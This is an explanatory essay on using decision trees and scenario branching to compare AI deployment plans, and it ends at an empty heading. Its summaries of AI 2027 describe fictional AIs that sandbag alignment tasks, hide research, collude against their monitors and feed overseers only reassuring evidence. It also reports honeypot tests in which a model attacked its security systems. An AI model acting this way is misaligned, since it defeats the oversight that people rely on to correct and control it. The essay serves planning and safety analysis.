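# Scenario branching: comparing alternative futures of an AI deployment plan

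## What a branch of a deployment plan is

Scenario branching is a planning method in which people lay out their choices, and the events that might follow each one, as alternative paths into the future, then compare where the paths lead. Management writers were teaching versions of it by the 1960s. The method suits a decision that developers of artificial intelligence now face. When a company finishes a new model, it must decide how to let people use it without yet knowing how the model will behave when they do.

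*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines deployment as the release of AI systems as standalone models, applications or services. A developer can release a model gradually, restrict it to approved users, or keep it on its own servers and give people remote access. A deployment plan sets out who gets access to the model and when, what safeguards come with it, and what the developer will do if something goes wrong.

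Companies fill in these parts differently. Google withheld its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public in September 2026 and began with a limited release, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment by G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, to start new frontier models with trusted users and to open them fully only after exhaustive risk assessments. Anthropic varies the safeguards with the user. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. The Mythos version has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme.

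Waiting is also a deployment decision. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A plan also needs instructions for when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident plan under which staff triage a report, investigate the incident's cause and extent, contain the harm and then work on the underlying fault. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades control over AI deployment partly on arrangements for suspension, withdrawal, rollback (a return to an earlier version) or human takeover.

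### Nodes, branches and rules

These parts depend on one another and on events, so a simple list of intentions represents them poorly. A developer that gives a model to a hundred testers must later decide whether to give it to a million people, and the sensible answer depends on what the testers found. A decision tree is a diagram for such choices. *Introduction to Decision Trees*, a textbook chapter, presents it as a model for sequential decisions under uncertainty that shows the decisions to make, the events that may occur, and the outcome of each combination. Magee (1964), in *Decision Trees for Decision-Making*, explained the method to managers using the example of a chemical company that must build either a small plant or a large one for a new product. Building the small plant is similar to a staged release, because the company can enlarge it later if sales go well.

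A tree has two kinds of fork. At a decision node, the planner makes a choice, such as whether to release or hold a model. At a chance node, something outside the planner's control determines what happens next, such as whether a fault shows up in the first month of use. A branch is one path through the tree, from now to an outcome.

Whether a fork counts as choice or chance depends on whose plan it is. In June 2026, OpenAI gave its new model GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the Trump administration had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). In OpenAI's tree, the request is a chance node and the company's response is a decision node, while in the administration's tree the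 request itself is a decision node. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI governance, makes the same point about the field's larger uncertainties, which may be fixed conditions for one actor but something another actor can change.

A more serious worry about chance nodes is that drawing a risk as one makes it look outside the planner's control. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. A tree can show this dependence if it starts early enough to include decisions about training, which strongly affect the odds that a model will have a given fault. A tree that starts with the finished model takes those decisions as given. By then the model either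 has the fault or lacks it, and the planner can only find out which.

A plan is a rule for what to do at each decision node. A plan is easy to confuse with a single path, because afterwards only one path has happened. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, bars OpenAI from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model still under development reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, the policy also requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI adopted this rule in 2025, before anyone could know which clause would apply to its model Astra.

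In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for the unreleased model Astra, and scaled up the testing of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company had since gathered more evidence, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and delayed parts of its development and release. OpenAI now planned to give the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first and widen access for defensive work later. That sequence is one branch. The rule also covers the branch in which Astra reached only the High level, but the history alone doesn't show what OpenAI would have done there.

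Rules of this form apply even to single tasks. Astra runs under a monitor that can halt an action it classifies as unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before work continues, while for customers using OpenAI's API, OpenAI stops the task.

Published policies are seldom complete rules, however. The phrase "sufficiently minimised" leaves much to judgement at the time, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations of the internal group that advises on safeguards. The governance framework closes part of this gap. OpenAI has at times treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, and it undertakes to write down the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. Each of these conditions identifies a decision node in advance. Where a plan has no instruction for a node, two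 readers can assume different instructions and end up comparing different plans under the same name.

### The running example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and then finds an ambiguous warning sign in it. OpenAI, for example, built "honeypot" tests that gave a model the chance to attack the security systems around a hard task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment. OpenAI cautions that the figure describes the test conditions and not normal use. A developer with a result like this does not know how much the behavior will matter outside the laboratory.

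The developer in the example can release the model now, release it in stages, or hold it back and retrain it. The outcome of each option depends on the state of the world, meaning one complete way the facts outside the planner's control could be. The philosopher Johanna Thoma introduces the idea with someone deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. The two actions are the rows of a table, the two states are the columns, and each entry describes the outcome of that action in that state. Staying at home leads to "life as usual" in both columns, since the condition of the boat makes no difference on land. Tables of this kind have been standard since the statistician Leonard Savage's work in 1954.

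Uncertain facts can combine in an enormous number of ways. Convergence Analysis counts 486 combinations in a study of European competition law that used a handful of uncertain factors, and 15,116,544 in a study of AI risk that used fourteen. It also explains why planners should not avoid this problem by examining each factor alone: someone who prefers slow AI progress in general might still prefer fast progress if making AI safe turns out to be easy. Planners therefore group the combinations into a few states that matter for the choice at hand. The example has three: the warning is a false alarm, the model has a real fault that monitoring catches, or it has a real fault that monitoring misses.

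A payoff is the value the planner gives to the outcome of one option in one state of the world. The payoffs in the table below are invented, their units are arbitrary, and higher numbers are better.

| Option | False alarm (probability 0.80) | Real fault that monitoring catches (0.15) | Real fault that monitoring misses (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 20 | −400 |
| Staged release | 70 | 50 | −30 |
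| Hold and retrain | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each row is a plan and each cell is the end of a branch, so the table has nine branches. The label "Staged release" could cover four different rules, because the developer may widen access or stop if the first stage produces no alert, and may continue or withdraw the model if it does. In this example, the developer widens access if there is no alert and withdraws the model if there is one. "Release now" also includes withdrawal after an alert, but by then the whole public has had access to the model.

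The numbers depend on several assumptions. If monitoring misses the fault, a staged release leads to a loss of only 30, compared with 400 for an immediate release, because the example assumes that the harm appears while few people have access and that it reveals the fault. If the fault stayed dormant until the last stage, the two rows would be much more similar. The bottom row is the same in every state because the example assumes that retraining removes any fault and that the loss from the delay is the same whether or not there was one. A developer that holds its model back never tests the monitoring, so the second state must mean a fault that monitoring would catch if the model were released, and the third a fault that it would miss. The three probabilities add up to 1, which leaves none for a catch-all "anything else" branch.

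### Deterministic branches and random simulation

Every cell holds a single number because the branches are deterministic, meaning that the planner fixes every step by assumption and each branch has only one outcome. This doesn't mean that the future itself is fixed. Sapp (2009), in an online copy of an article written for the CIA, separates two uses of a decision tree: a deterministic one, which shows a series of true-or-false steps, and a probabilistic one, which adds subjective likelihoods. The table combines them by attaching a probability to each column while keeping the outcome in each cell fixed.

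The usual alternative is a simulation that draws outcomes at random. The analyst replaces each fixed step with a range of possible values and a probability for each. These steps might include how many people use the model in the first week, how many days pass before anyone notices the fault, and how much damage the fault does per day. A computer draws one value for each step, works out the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of outcomes for each plan.

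Drawing only the column at random would add little, because the table already shows that in 1,000 runs of "release now", about 800 would end at 100, about 150 at 20 and about 50 at −400. Drawing the outcome within the cell at random is more useful. Suppose that a missed fault after immediate release does no harm in nine runs out of ten and causes a loss of 4,000 in the tenth. The average loss is 400, so the table would show −400, just as it would if every run lost exactly 400. A company that could survive a loss of 400 but not one of 4,000 would want to know which case it was in, and a deterministic branch doesn't show this.

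In return, the planner can trace a difference in results to its cause. With a missed fault, staged release does better than immediate release by 370 points, and since everything else on the two branches is the same, the whole difference comes from how many people had the model when the harm began. In a simulation, two single runs differ in their random draws as well as in the plan, so the analyst needs many runs, or the same draws for both plans, to see the effect of the choice. A small simulation can also miss rare states. In twenty runs there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that the missed fault never comes up, whereas the table has a column for it however unlikely it is.

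Open University's *Decision trees*, a unit from a free course on legal research, claims a related benefit, that if something goes wrong, people can go back over the decision and find the point where they took the wrong option. A tree does help people find the choice they made, but a bad outcome doesn't prove that the choice was wrong. A developer may choose sensibly and still end at a bad outcome because the state with a probability of 0.05 occurred. The tree also shows only what the planner assumed. A reader can see where the guess of 370 was used, but not whether it is a good guess.

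Planners take three approaches to choosing a row from the table. The first is to write out a few branches as detailed, concrete stories and check whether each step is believable. The second is to compare the expected value of each row, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by the probability of each state. The third is to look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably in most states even if it is best in none. Planners often do this by comparing regret, which is how much worse an option does in a state than the best option for that state. People who work on AI strategy tend to mix these approaches. Convergence Analysis would ideally have a strategy that works in every scenario, but expects that most will work only in some, and that planners must then judge which scenarios are likelier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research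 organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to spend less effort on precise probabilities and more on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for.

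## The case for a few branches written out in detail

The −30 for a staged release in the running example depends on somebody tracing the harm back to the model and the developer then withdrawing the model before the next stage. Writers of detailed scenarios want that sequence written out first, so that readers can judge each step. They think many plans for AI sound sensible only because nobody has had to say who does what, and in what order.

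The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is a leading advocate of this approach. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story of AI development from 2025 to 2030 with two endings. In the online edition, the group explains that claims about the future are often vague, so they tried to be concrete and quantitative, even though this meant showing one future out of many.

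Working out each step of their scenario forced Kokotajlo and colleagues to be much more specific than people usually are in discussions of AI, and they believe it gave them a better sense of the strategic situation. They think they would have lost much of the project's value if they had stopped at an abstract claim, such as that a highly intelligent AI would find some way to defeat people. Detail also makes a disagreement easier to locate. A critic can name the month in which the story first goes wrong and write a different branch from there, as they invite readers to do.

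They started from the present, asked what would happen next, wrote that period, and continued until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. The first ending they finished described a disaster. They wrote the second to show a more hopeful outcome as well, from roughly the same starting point.

### AI 2027 up to the fork

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its fictional Chinese competitor. OpenBrain uses each AI model to speed up the research that leads to the next. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. Agent-2 raises that to three times as fast in January 2027. Agent-4 raises it to about 50 times as fast in September 2027, when 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human thinking speed.

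China, which has much less computing power, centralizes its AI research in 2026 and steals Agent-2 in February 2027. By the autumn, China's DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. That gap shapes every later decision because OpenBrain would lose its lead if it paused for longer.

Meanwhile OpenBrain loses its ability to check its models' goals. From March 2027 the models reason in long strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of English, as earlier models did. Outside a narrow range of checkable tasks, training also can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest, so it rewards both. Agent-4 ends up misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Its job is to design its successor, Agent-5, and it secretly works to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4.

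OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, but no proof. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks. Noise would normally make a model worse, so the result suggests that Agent-4 was doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, indicate that copies are processing ideas about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. The team also builds deliberately misaligned models and finds that its training methods would neither remove nor reveal the misalignment, so Agent-4 could be misaligned without anyone knowing.

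In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and the worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the probes often raise false alarms and that Agent-4, even if misaligned, can do little harm while older models monitor it in secure data centres. They add that the US would lose its lead during a pause unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes extra safety training and better monitoring as a compromise, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

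The committee then votes 6–4, in one ending to keep using Agent-4 and in the other to slow down and reassess. Two members switching sides would turn one result into the other.

Agent-4 is misaligned in both endings of AI 2027, so the scenario compares two responses to a real fault. It has no ending for a false alarm, in which a slowdown would sacrifice the lead and gain little. AI 2027 also describes it as very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case the committee would have had no warning to vote on.

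### The race ending

In the race ending, after the vote to continue, OpenBrain changes the document that describes how its models should behave and does some retraining. The warning signs disappear, but the fault remains. The running example assumes that retraining works, and in this case a developer that looked only for the old signs would believe that it had.

Agent-4 now behaves more cautiously and builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Older models still monitor it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak to follow its work, and Agent-4 is colluding with it. Agent-5 learns what evidence would alarm or reassure the committee and supplies only the reassuring evidence. China's leaders, frightened by their own researchers' warnings, offer large concessions in return for a pause. The American president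 refuses because the United States is winning.

AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month when people could have kept control. During 2028 Agent-5 becomes available to the public and advises most senior officials. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America, and both countries fill special economic zones with robot factories. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both peoples but actually serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it together. In mid-2030, once people are an obstacle to its expansion, it kills them with biological weapons.

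### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain starts with a modest step. It locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 had used to communicate, so they have to message each other in English. Weaker models can search these messages for lies. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise as before.

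The researchers then take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its past research. Because the copies can't agree on a story, they contradict one another. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to understand the inside of a neural network and had hidden this so it could use the knowledge to control its successor. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

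Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but its overseers would notice any plot. It multiplies the speed of research by only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead by switching. The president compensates by transferring most of the computing power of five other American companies to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. By January 2028 the researchers have tried many training methods, read the resulting models' reasoning, and found a method that produces an aligned model, Safer-2.

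The slowdown is short, ending in February 2028 when Safer-3 presents the president with several options, including a deal with China, and he decides to race. By April OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every task. AIs have written most of the tests and arguments for its safety, and the human researchers know they will not get a second attempt.

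Safer-4 is aligned, but its Chinese counterpart is not. The Chinese AI secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space, and the two AIs design a joint successor to enforce their bargain. The race ending has a similar treaty, but in this one an AI aligned with its makers is a party to it, and people survive. By 2030 a bloodless coup has overthrown the Chinese government, countries are joining a world government under American control, and people are beginning to settle the solar system.

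Even this ending leaves a small group in charge. In its own summary, the AI Futures Project describes a superintelligence aligned to senior company and government officials, which gives them power over everyone else's future. In an appendix, it considers whether the committee would hand this power back to democratic institutions, and concludes that either outcome is possible.

AI 2027 recommends neither of its two endings. Its authors think the vote to slow down was better than the vote to race, but they reject many of the other choices in both branches. The slowdown ending is their best guess at how people might muddle through, and it rests on technical assumptions they call optimistic. They suggest that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something similar, and ask those companies to write a scenario of what they hope will happen, even if it is only ten pages long.

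### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025 AI Futures Project turned that request into a test for anyone with a policy proposal. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks the proposer to write a plausible, concrete story in which the proposal makes the world better. The group distinguishes scenario scrutiny, which examines one plan and tries to improve it, from scenario planning, which explores many possible futures and prepares for them.

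The writer puts the policy into a world that otherwise develops as expected, and after each event asks what happens next. The writer also checks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If a government in the story ignores an obvious opportunity, the writer must explain why or change the story. Other people can then challenge the draft by asking what would happen if, for example, alignment were much harder than the writer expects or the chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator.

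At the simplest level, writing out a branch in detail can show that a proposal has little content. The group's example is a call for democratic, multinational development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Hardly anyone objects to democracy, but a person who tries to write the story may find that they have not decided what anyone would do. The group adds that some proposals of this kind have substance.

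A story can also show that an analogy fails. Unlike earlier machines, AGI could do the work that people retrain for, so retraining programmes may fail even though past automation created new kinds of work. The writer runs into this problem when deciding where displaced office workers go. The workers might move into manual work, or into jobs for which customers want a human, but there may be too few of these jobs, and automated researchers may soon solve robotics and automate the manual ones too.

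Other plans set a goal without specifying what to do after reaching it. Many AI strategies, for example, aim to beat China to AGI. The group quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could hack Chinese AI projects, seek United Nations backing for air strikes, sell China the technology, or simply enjoy faster growth until China caught up. These choices lead to very different futures.

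Many plans depend on somebody not pursuing their own interests. Countries that sign an AI safety agreement would otherwise be racing each other, so they will probably look for ways out of it. A writer who forgets this will describe a treaty that works too smoothly. Similarly, the staged release in the running example requires withdrawal after an alert, but a manager whose bonus depends on wider access has a reason to dismiss a weak alert. Withdrawal also becomes more expensive if a competitor launches a similar model during the first stage. The story needs to give a reason the developer would follow its rule anyway, such as an independent team that decides what counts as an alert.

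One of the group's examples comes from a draft of its next scenario, in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI that could program better than any human. The group then noticed that such an agreement would be much harder to make robust without technology to verify that both sides were complying, and that much of this technology did not exist. It therefore added a crash programme to develop the technology earlier in the story. The discovery also changed which policies the group now prioritises. This is good evidence that writing a story can improve a plan, although it comes from people who already favoured the method.

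A sound proposal can also miss the main problem. The group considers how a law that makes AI developers liable for the harm they cause would fare in the scenario of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain must choose between continuing with a model that may be misaligned and giving up its lead to DeepCent. Liability might have prevented some risky releases in earlier years, but it does little to resolve that choice. A supporter could answer that the law addresses a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI, or that it is only one part of a larger package. The group accepts both answers. It suggests that supporters of a small measure find a scenario in which the measure matters, then ask how likely that scenario is and how far they had to depart from their expectations to reach it.

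A commenter on the post argued that the equilibrium check fails for leaders such as Donald Trump, whose decisions on tariffs and export controls the commenter attributed to ego or whim. The group had already noted that actors don't always serve their own interests, because they may lack information or fail to coordinate, and asked only that writers give the reason when this happens. This keeps the check usable but weakens it, because a writer can explain almost any event, including a convenient one, by saying that the president acted on impulse.

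The group concedes several drawbacks. Readers of a story can't see which parts the writer is sure of, and it would be awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability". Debate can then get stuck on details that don't matter. Stories also take longer to read than lists of principles, which is a problem for busy officials. Being concrete may make writers more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped.

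The group considers attachment to a single story perhaps the most serious drawback. Even the best guess about the future may be unlikely, and people tend to overrate the probability of events they can easily imagine, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. To counter this, the group writes several scenarios with different starting conditions and prefers policies that would also work in many other futures. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), for example, changes the world of *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind.

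Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The group compares the test to the requirements for a construction bid, where a client will reasonably demand a blueprint, a budget and structural calculations from every bidder but won't hire a firm merely because it supplied them. The group does call it "a big red flag" if a proposer cannot write a story in which the policy solves the hard problems.

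How much the test screens out depends on how strictly someone judges what is "plausible". Almost any policy helps in some imaginable future, so a lenient judge would reject very little, but a strict judge might reject a good policy because the writer lacked the knowledge or imagination to describe how it would work. The policy's proposer is poorly placed to judge this, which is one reason to let other people play some of the parts.

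### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, each participant plays one actor, such as the American president, the Chinese leadership or the head of an AI company. In each round, a facilitator describes the situation, the players announce what their actors do, and the facilitator works out the consequences, which become the starting point for the next round. The record of all the rounds is a branch. Another set of players can start from the same situation, choose differently at some point, and produce a second branch.

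The AI Futures Project ran such exercises while researching *AI 2027*. It values them partly because the resulting scenarios are roughly in equilibrium. Someone playing the Chinese government has the job of looking for loopholes in a treaty, which a lone writer could forget to do. The group similarly says that war plans should take some account of how the enemy might react.

In the running example, a developer could assign people to play its safety team, its sales department, a competitor and an early customer. The safety player might receive a minor alert every day and have to decide how serious an alert must be to justify withdrawing the model. The rule for the staged release doesn't set that threshold, and nothing in the table shows that it is missing.

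Exercises work less well for actors unlike the people playing them. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare forecasting the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A person playing such an AI can only offer moves a human would think of. Players also draw on a shared stock of ideas about how AI will develop, so ten exercises with similar people may produce less variety than one would expect.

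### AI 2040 and its five plans

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which recommends what its authors call "Plan A", the least bad plan they know of. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. They do not expect governments to follow the plan, and put the chance at 3 to 15 percent, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

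The scenario's branches share the same setting up to 2029. The consultancy SmarterX reports that the scenario opens in 2027 with two American workforces, 165 million people and millions of AI agents. By 2028, data centres cost twice as much as the US military budget, and the presidential candidates are considering five plans. Without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

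The five plans differ in how the United States deals with the AI race. It makes a deal with China under Plan A, sabotages its rivals under Plan B, uses its lead to work on safety under Plan C, races under Plan D, and tries to shut down development of more advanced AI under Plan S. The group's earlier scenario helps show what most of these plans would require.

Plan D resembles the race ending of *AI 2027* and ends well only if the AIs are aligned without a slowdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that most of the people they have talked to at leading AI companies do not think they will need to slow down, so supporters of racing could accept the whole account of OpenBrain's strategy and reject only the claim that Agent-4 is misaligned.

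Plan C is close to the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain gives up its lead to redesign its models. It assumes that the leader has enough time and that the safety work succeeds before that time runs out. OpenBrain had a two-month lead and needed its competitors' computing power to recover. In the later scenario with three leading American companies, it would be only one month ahead of its nearest rivals.

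Plan B is meant to create more time by slowing others down, which depends on sabotage working and the victim not responding with war. In *AI 2027*, the first American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage because China has cut its main computing site off from outside networks. Later attacks slow Chinese progress by 40%, but by then China has considered going to war and the Pentagon has drawn up plans to strike Chinese data centres.

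Plan A starts from the deal that the president refused in the slowdown ending. Scott Alexander, who co-authored *AI 2027* and contributed some writing to the new scenario, describes how it works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design or make them. They then locate existing chips through customer records, helped by the fact that large data centres are hard to hide. This would find an estimated 98.5% of the chips. Finally, they move the chips to licensed sites where each side can inspect the other's work. The inspections rely on the kind of verification technology that was missing from the group's draft, and Alexander thinks it would take one to two years to prepare.

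With the inspections in place, both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans. These systems may still be misaligned, so safety depends mainly on control, meaning guards, constant monitoring, and data connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The AIs work on alignment, among many other things. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, note that the economy roughly doubles every year and that only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single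 year.

Plan S seems safer because nobody would have to control millions of brilliant and possibly misaligned AIs. The argument against it is that agreements between rivals often don't last as long as a pause would need to. Alexander cites the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for decades but broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026. If a shutdown collapsed after many years without progress on alignment, the race would start again with better chips and algorithms. As technology improved, a hidden project would also need less equipment, until an agreement became impossible to verify. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would remain possible during a pause, and advanced AI might help prevent them.

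A supporter of Plan S could reply that a treaty might also require both sides to destroy chips and close factories, so that a restart would take many years. The disagreement is then about which safeguard is more likely to fail first. Plan A relies on data centres to contain very capable AIs for years, while Plan S relies on governments to keep a ban in force for as long as it takes to solve alignment without those AIs' help.

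Plan A assumes that America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it realistically would, which includes cheating when cheating would benefit it. In decision-tree terms, Plan A takes the best option at each American decision node and treats foreign responses as chance nodes. This approach suits a document that advises the American government.

The story therefore has to explain why China would sign the treaty. Alexander says that China shares some American fears about AI and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The plan also assumes that China hides as much computing power as it can, about 1.5% of its chips. The authors calculate that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, and they put its chance of success below 10%, so they conclude that China would not find it worth attempting. A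 reader on the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, arguing that China would benefit from the treaty slowing America down even if its secret project failed. This is a good objection to the claim that China would not cheat, but it weakens the plan less, because the plan can work even if China cheats, as long as the cheating fails.

The rule is harder to defend inside the United States. "America" in the story consists of a president, Congress, companies and voters, each with their own incentives, and the rule exempts them from the equilibrium check that the group recommends to everyone else. A reader of the group's announcement complained that the politics needed far more attention, since politicians do not choose policies the way the scenario assumes. Alexander admits that readers may doubt whether the political will would exist. The group answers that trustworthy AI forecasters would help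 voters and officials see which policies work, but this applies mostly to the 2030s, after the United States has already made its hardest choice by signing the treaty.

Alexander defends the plan as a minimum standard for other proposals. He wants voters who hear a politician propose banning data centres, weakening safety rules to compete with China, or retraining displaced workers to ask where the proposal eventually leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A. People who dislike Plan A would have to write out something better. He also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

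This is a fair demand if the rival plan gets the same treatment. In Plan A's story, America negotiates well and keeps to its treaty until 2040. A ban on data centres would look much worse beside it if the writer had Congress repeal the ban after two years, but the difference would come from how well each story's government behaves, and readers would learn little about the two policies.

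## Weighing the branches by probability

A detailed story shows where a plan leads if certain things happen, but decision analysts object that it gives a planner no way to choose when those things might not happen. In the running example, releasing now is best if the warning is a false alarm, a staged release is best if monitoring catches a real fault, and holding the model back is best if monitoring would miss it. A good writer could therefore make a convincing case for any of the three plans by setting the story in the state where that plan works best. *AI 2027* has no ending for a false alarm, so a reader who judged by it alone would favour caution however rare misaligned models were. Ranking the plans requires deciding how much each state should count, and decision analysts weight each state by its probability.

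### Expected value

Howard Raiffa at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford helped to turn this idea into a discipline in the 1960s. Its central quantity is expected value, the probability-weighted average of an option's payoffs:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first state, v₁ is the option's payoff in that state, and so on through all n states. The three plans in the example come out as follows:

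- Release now: (0.80 × 100) + (0.15 × 20) + (0.05 × −400) = 63
- Staged release: (0.80 × 70) + (0.15 × 50) + (0.05 × −30) = 62
- Hold and retrain: (0.80 × 30) + (0.15 × 30) + (0.05 × 30) = 30

The figure of 63 is only for comparing plans, and no actual release ends at it. Weighting by probability counts a 5% chance of losing 400 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 20. A developer that would go bankrupt after losing 400 shouldn't treat the two as equal. An analyst would tell it to replace −400 with a lower payoff that reflects how much the loss matters to it. If that payoff is below −420, the staged release has the higher expected value.

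The ranking is just as sensitive to the probabilities. If the chance of a caught fault stays at 0.15 and the chance of a missed fault is q, the chance of a false alarm is 0.85 − q. The expected value is 88 − 500q for releasing now and 67 − 100q for a staged release. They are equal when q is 0.0525. At 5% releasing now leads by one point, and at 6% it trails by three, 58 to 61. Few developers could tell a 5% chance of a missed fault from a 6% chance, and the option with the highest estimate is also the one whose rank is most likely to be the result of an error.

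The same formulas give a much firmer answer about the third option, holding the model back. It beats a staged release only if q is above 37%, so a developer that accepts the payoffs can rule it out without knowing q precisely and concentrate on how fast to release.

### Solving a tree backwards

A plan with several decision nodes needs an extra step, because the value of an early choice depends on what the planner will do later. The analyst starts at the ends of the branches and works back towards the present. At each chance node, they replace everything beyond it with a single expected value. At each decision node, they keep the option with the highest value and cross out the others. The result is a complete plan, with a chosen option at every decision node.

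Suppose the developer can run one more test before it chooses. The test flags 80% of models that have a real fault, whether or not monitoring would catch it, and wrongly flags 10% of models that have none. It will therefore flag the model 24% of the time (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10). After a flag, the chance of a missed fault rises from 5% to about 17%. After a clean result it falls to about 1%. The expected values after each result are:

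| Test result | Chance of this result | Release now | Staged release | Hold and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.24 | −23.3 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Clean | 0.76 | 90.3 | 67.9 | 30 |

Working backwards, the developer would choose a staged release after a flag and an immediate release after a clean result. The value of running the test is the probability-weighted average of the values of those two choices, (0.24 × 43.3) + (0.76 × 90.3), or about 79. Without the test, the developer's best option is worth 63, so the test is worth 16 points, minus the cost of running it.

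A perfect test sets an upper limit on such gains. If the developer could learn the true state before choosing, it would release after a false alarm (100), stage the release if monitoring would catch the fault (50), and hold if monitoring would miss it (30). The average is (0.80 × 100) + (0.15 × 50) + (0.05 × 30) = 89. The value of perfect information is the difference between this and the best the developer can do now, 89 − 63 = 26. A test is therefore not worth running if its expense and the harm done by the delay total more than 26 points, even if it is never wrong.

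The calculation also helps a developer decide what to test for. A test is worth nothing if its result couldn't change the developer's choice. Learning only whether the model has a real fault is worth 23 of the 26 points. Also learning whether monitoring would catch the fault adds the other 3, so a developer with a small budget should look for the fault first.

The case for testing is also less sensitive to the estimated chance of a missed fault than the case for releasing. If that chance is 10% instead of 5%, the ranking of the top two plans reverses, but the value of perfect information rises only from 26 to 28.5. If the chance is only 2%, the value falls to about 13.

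### Takeover risk and political will

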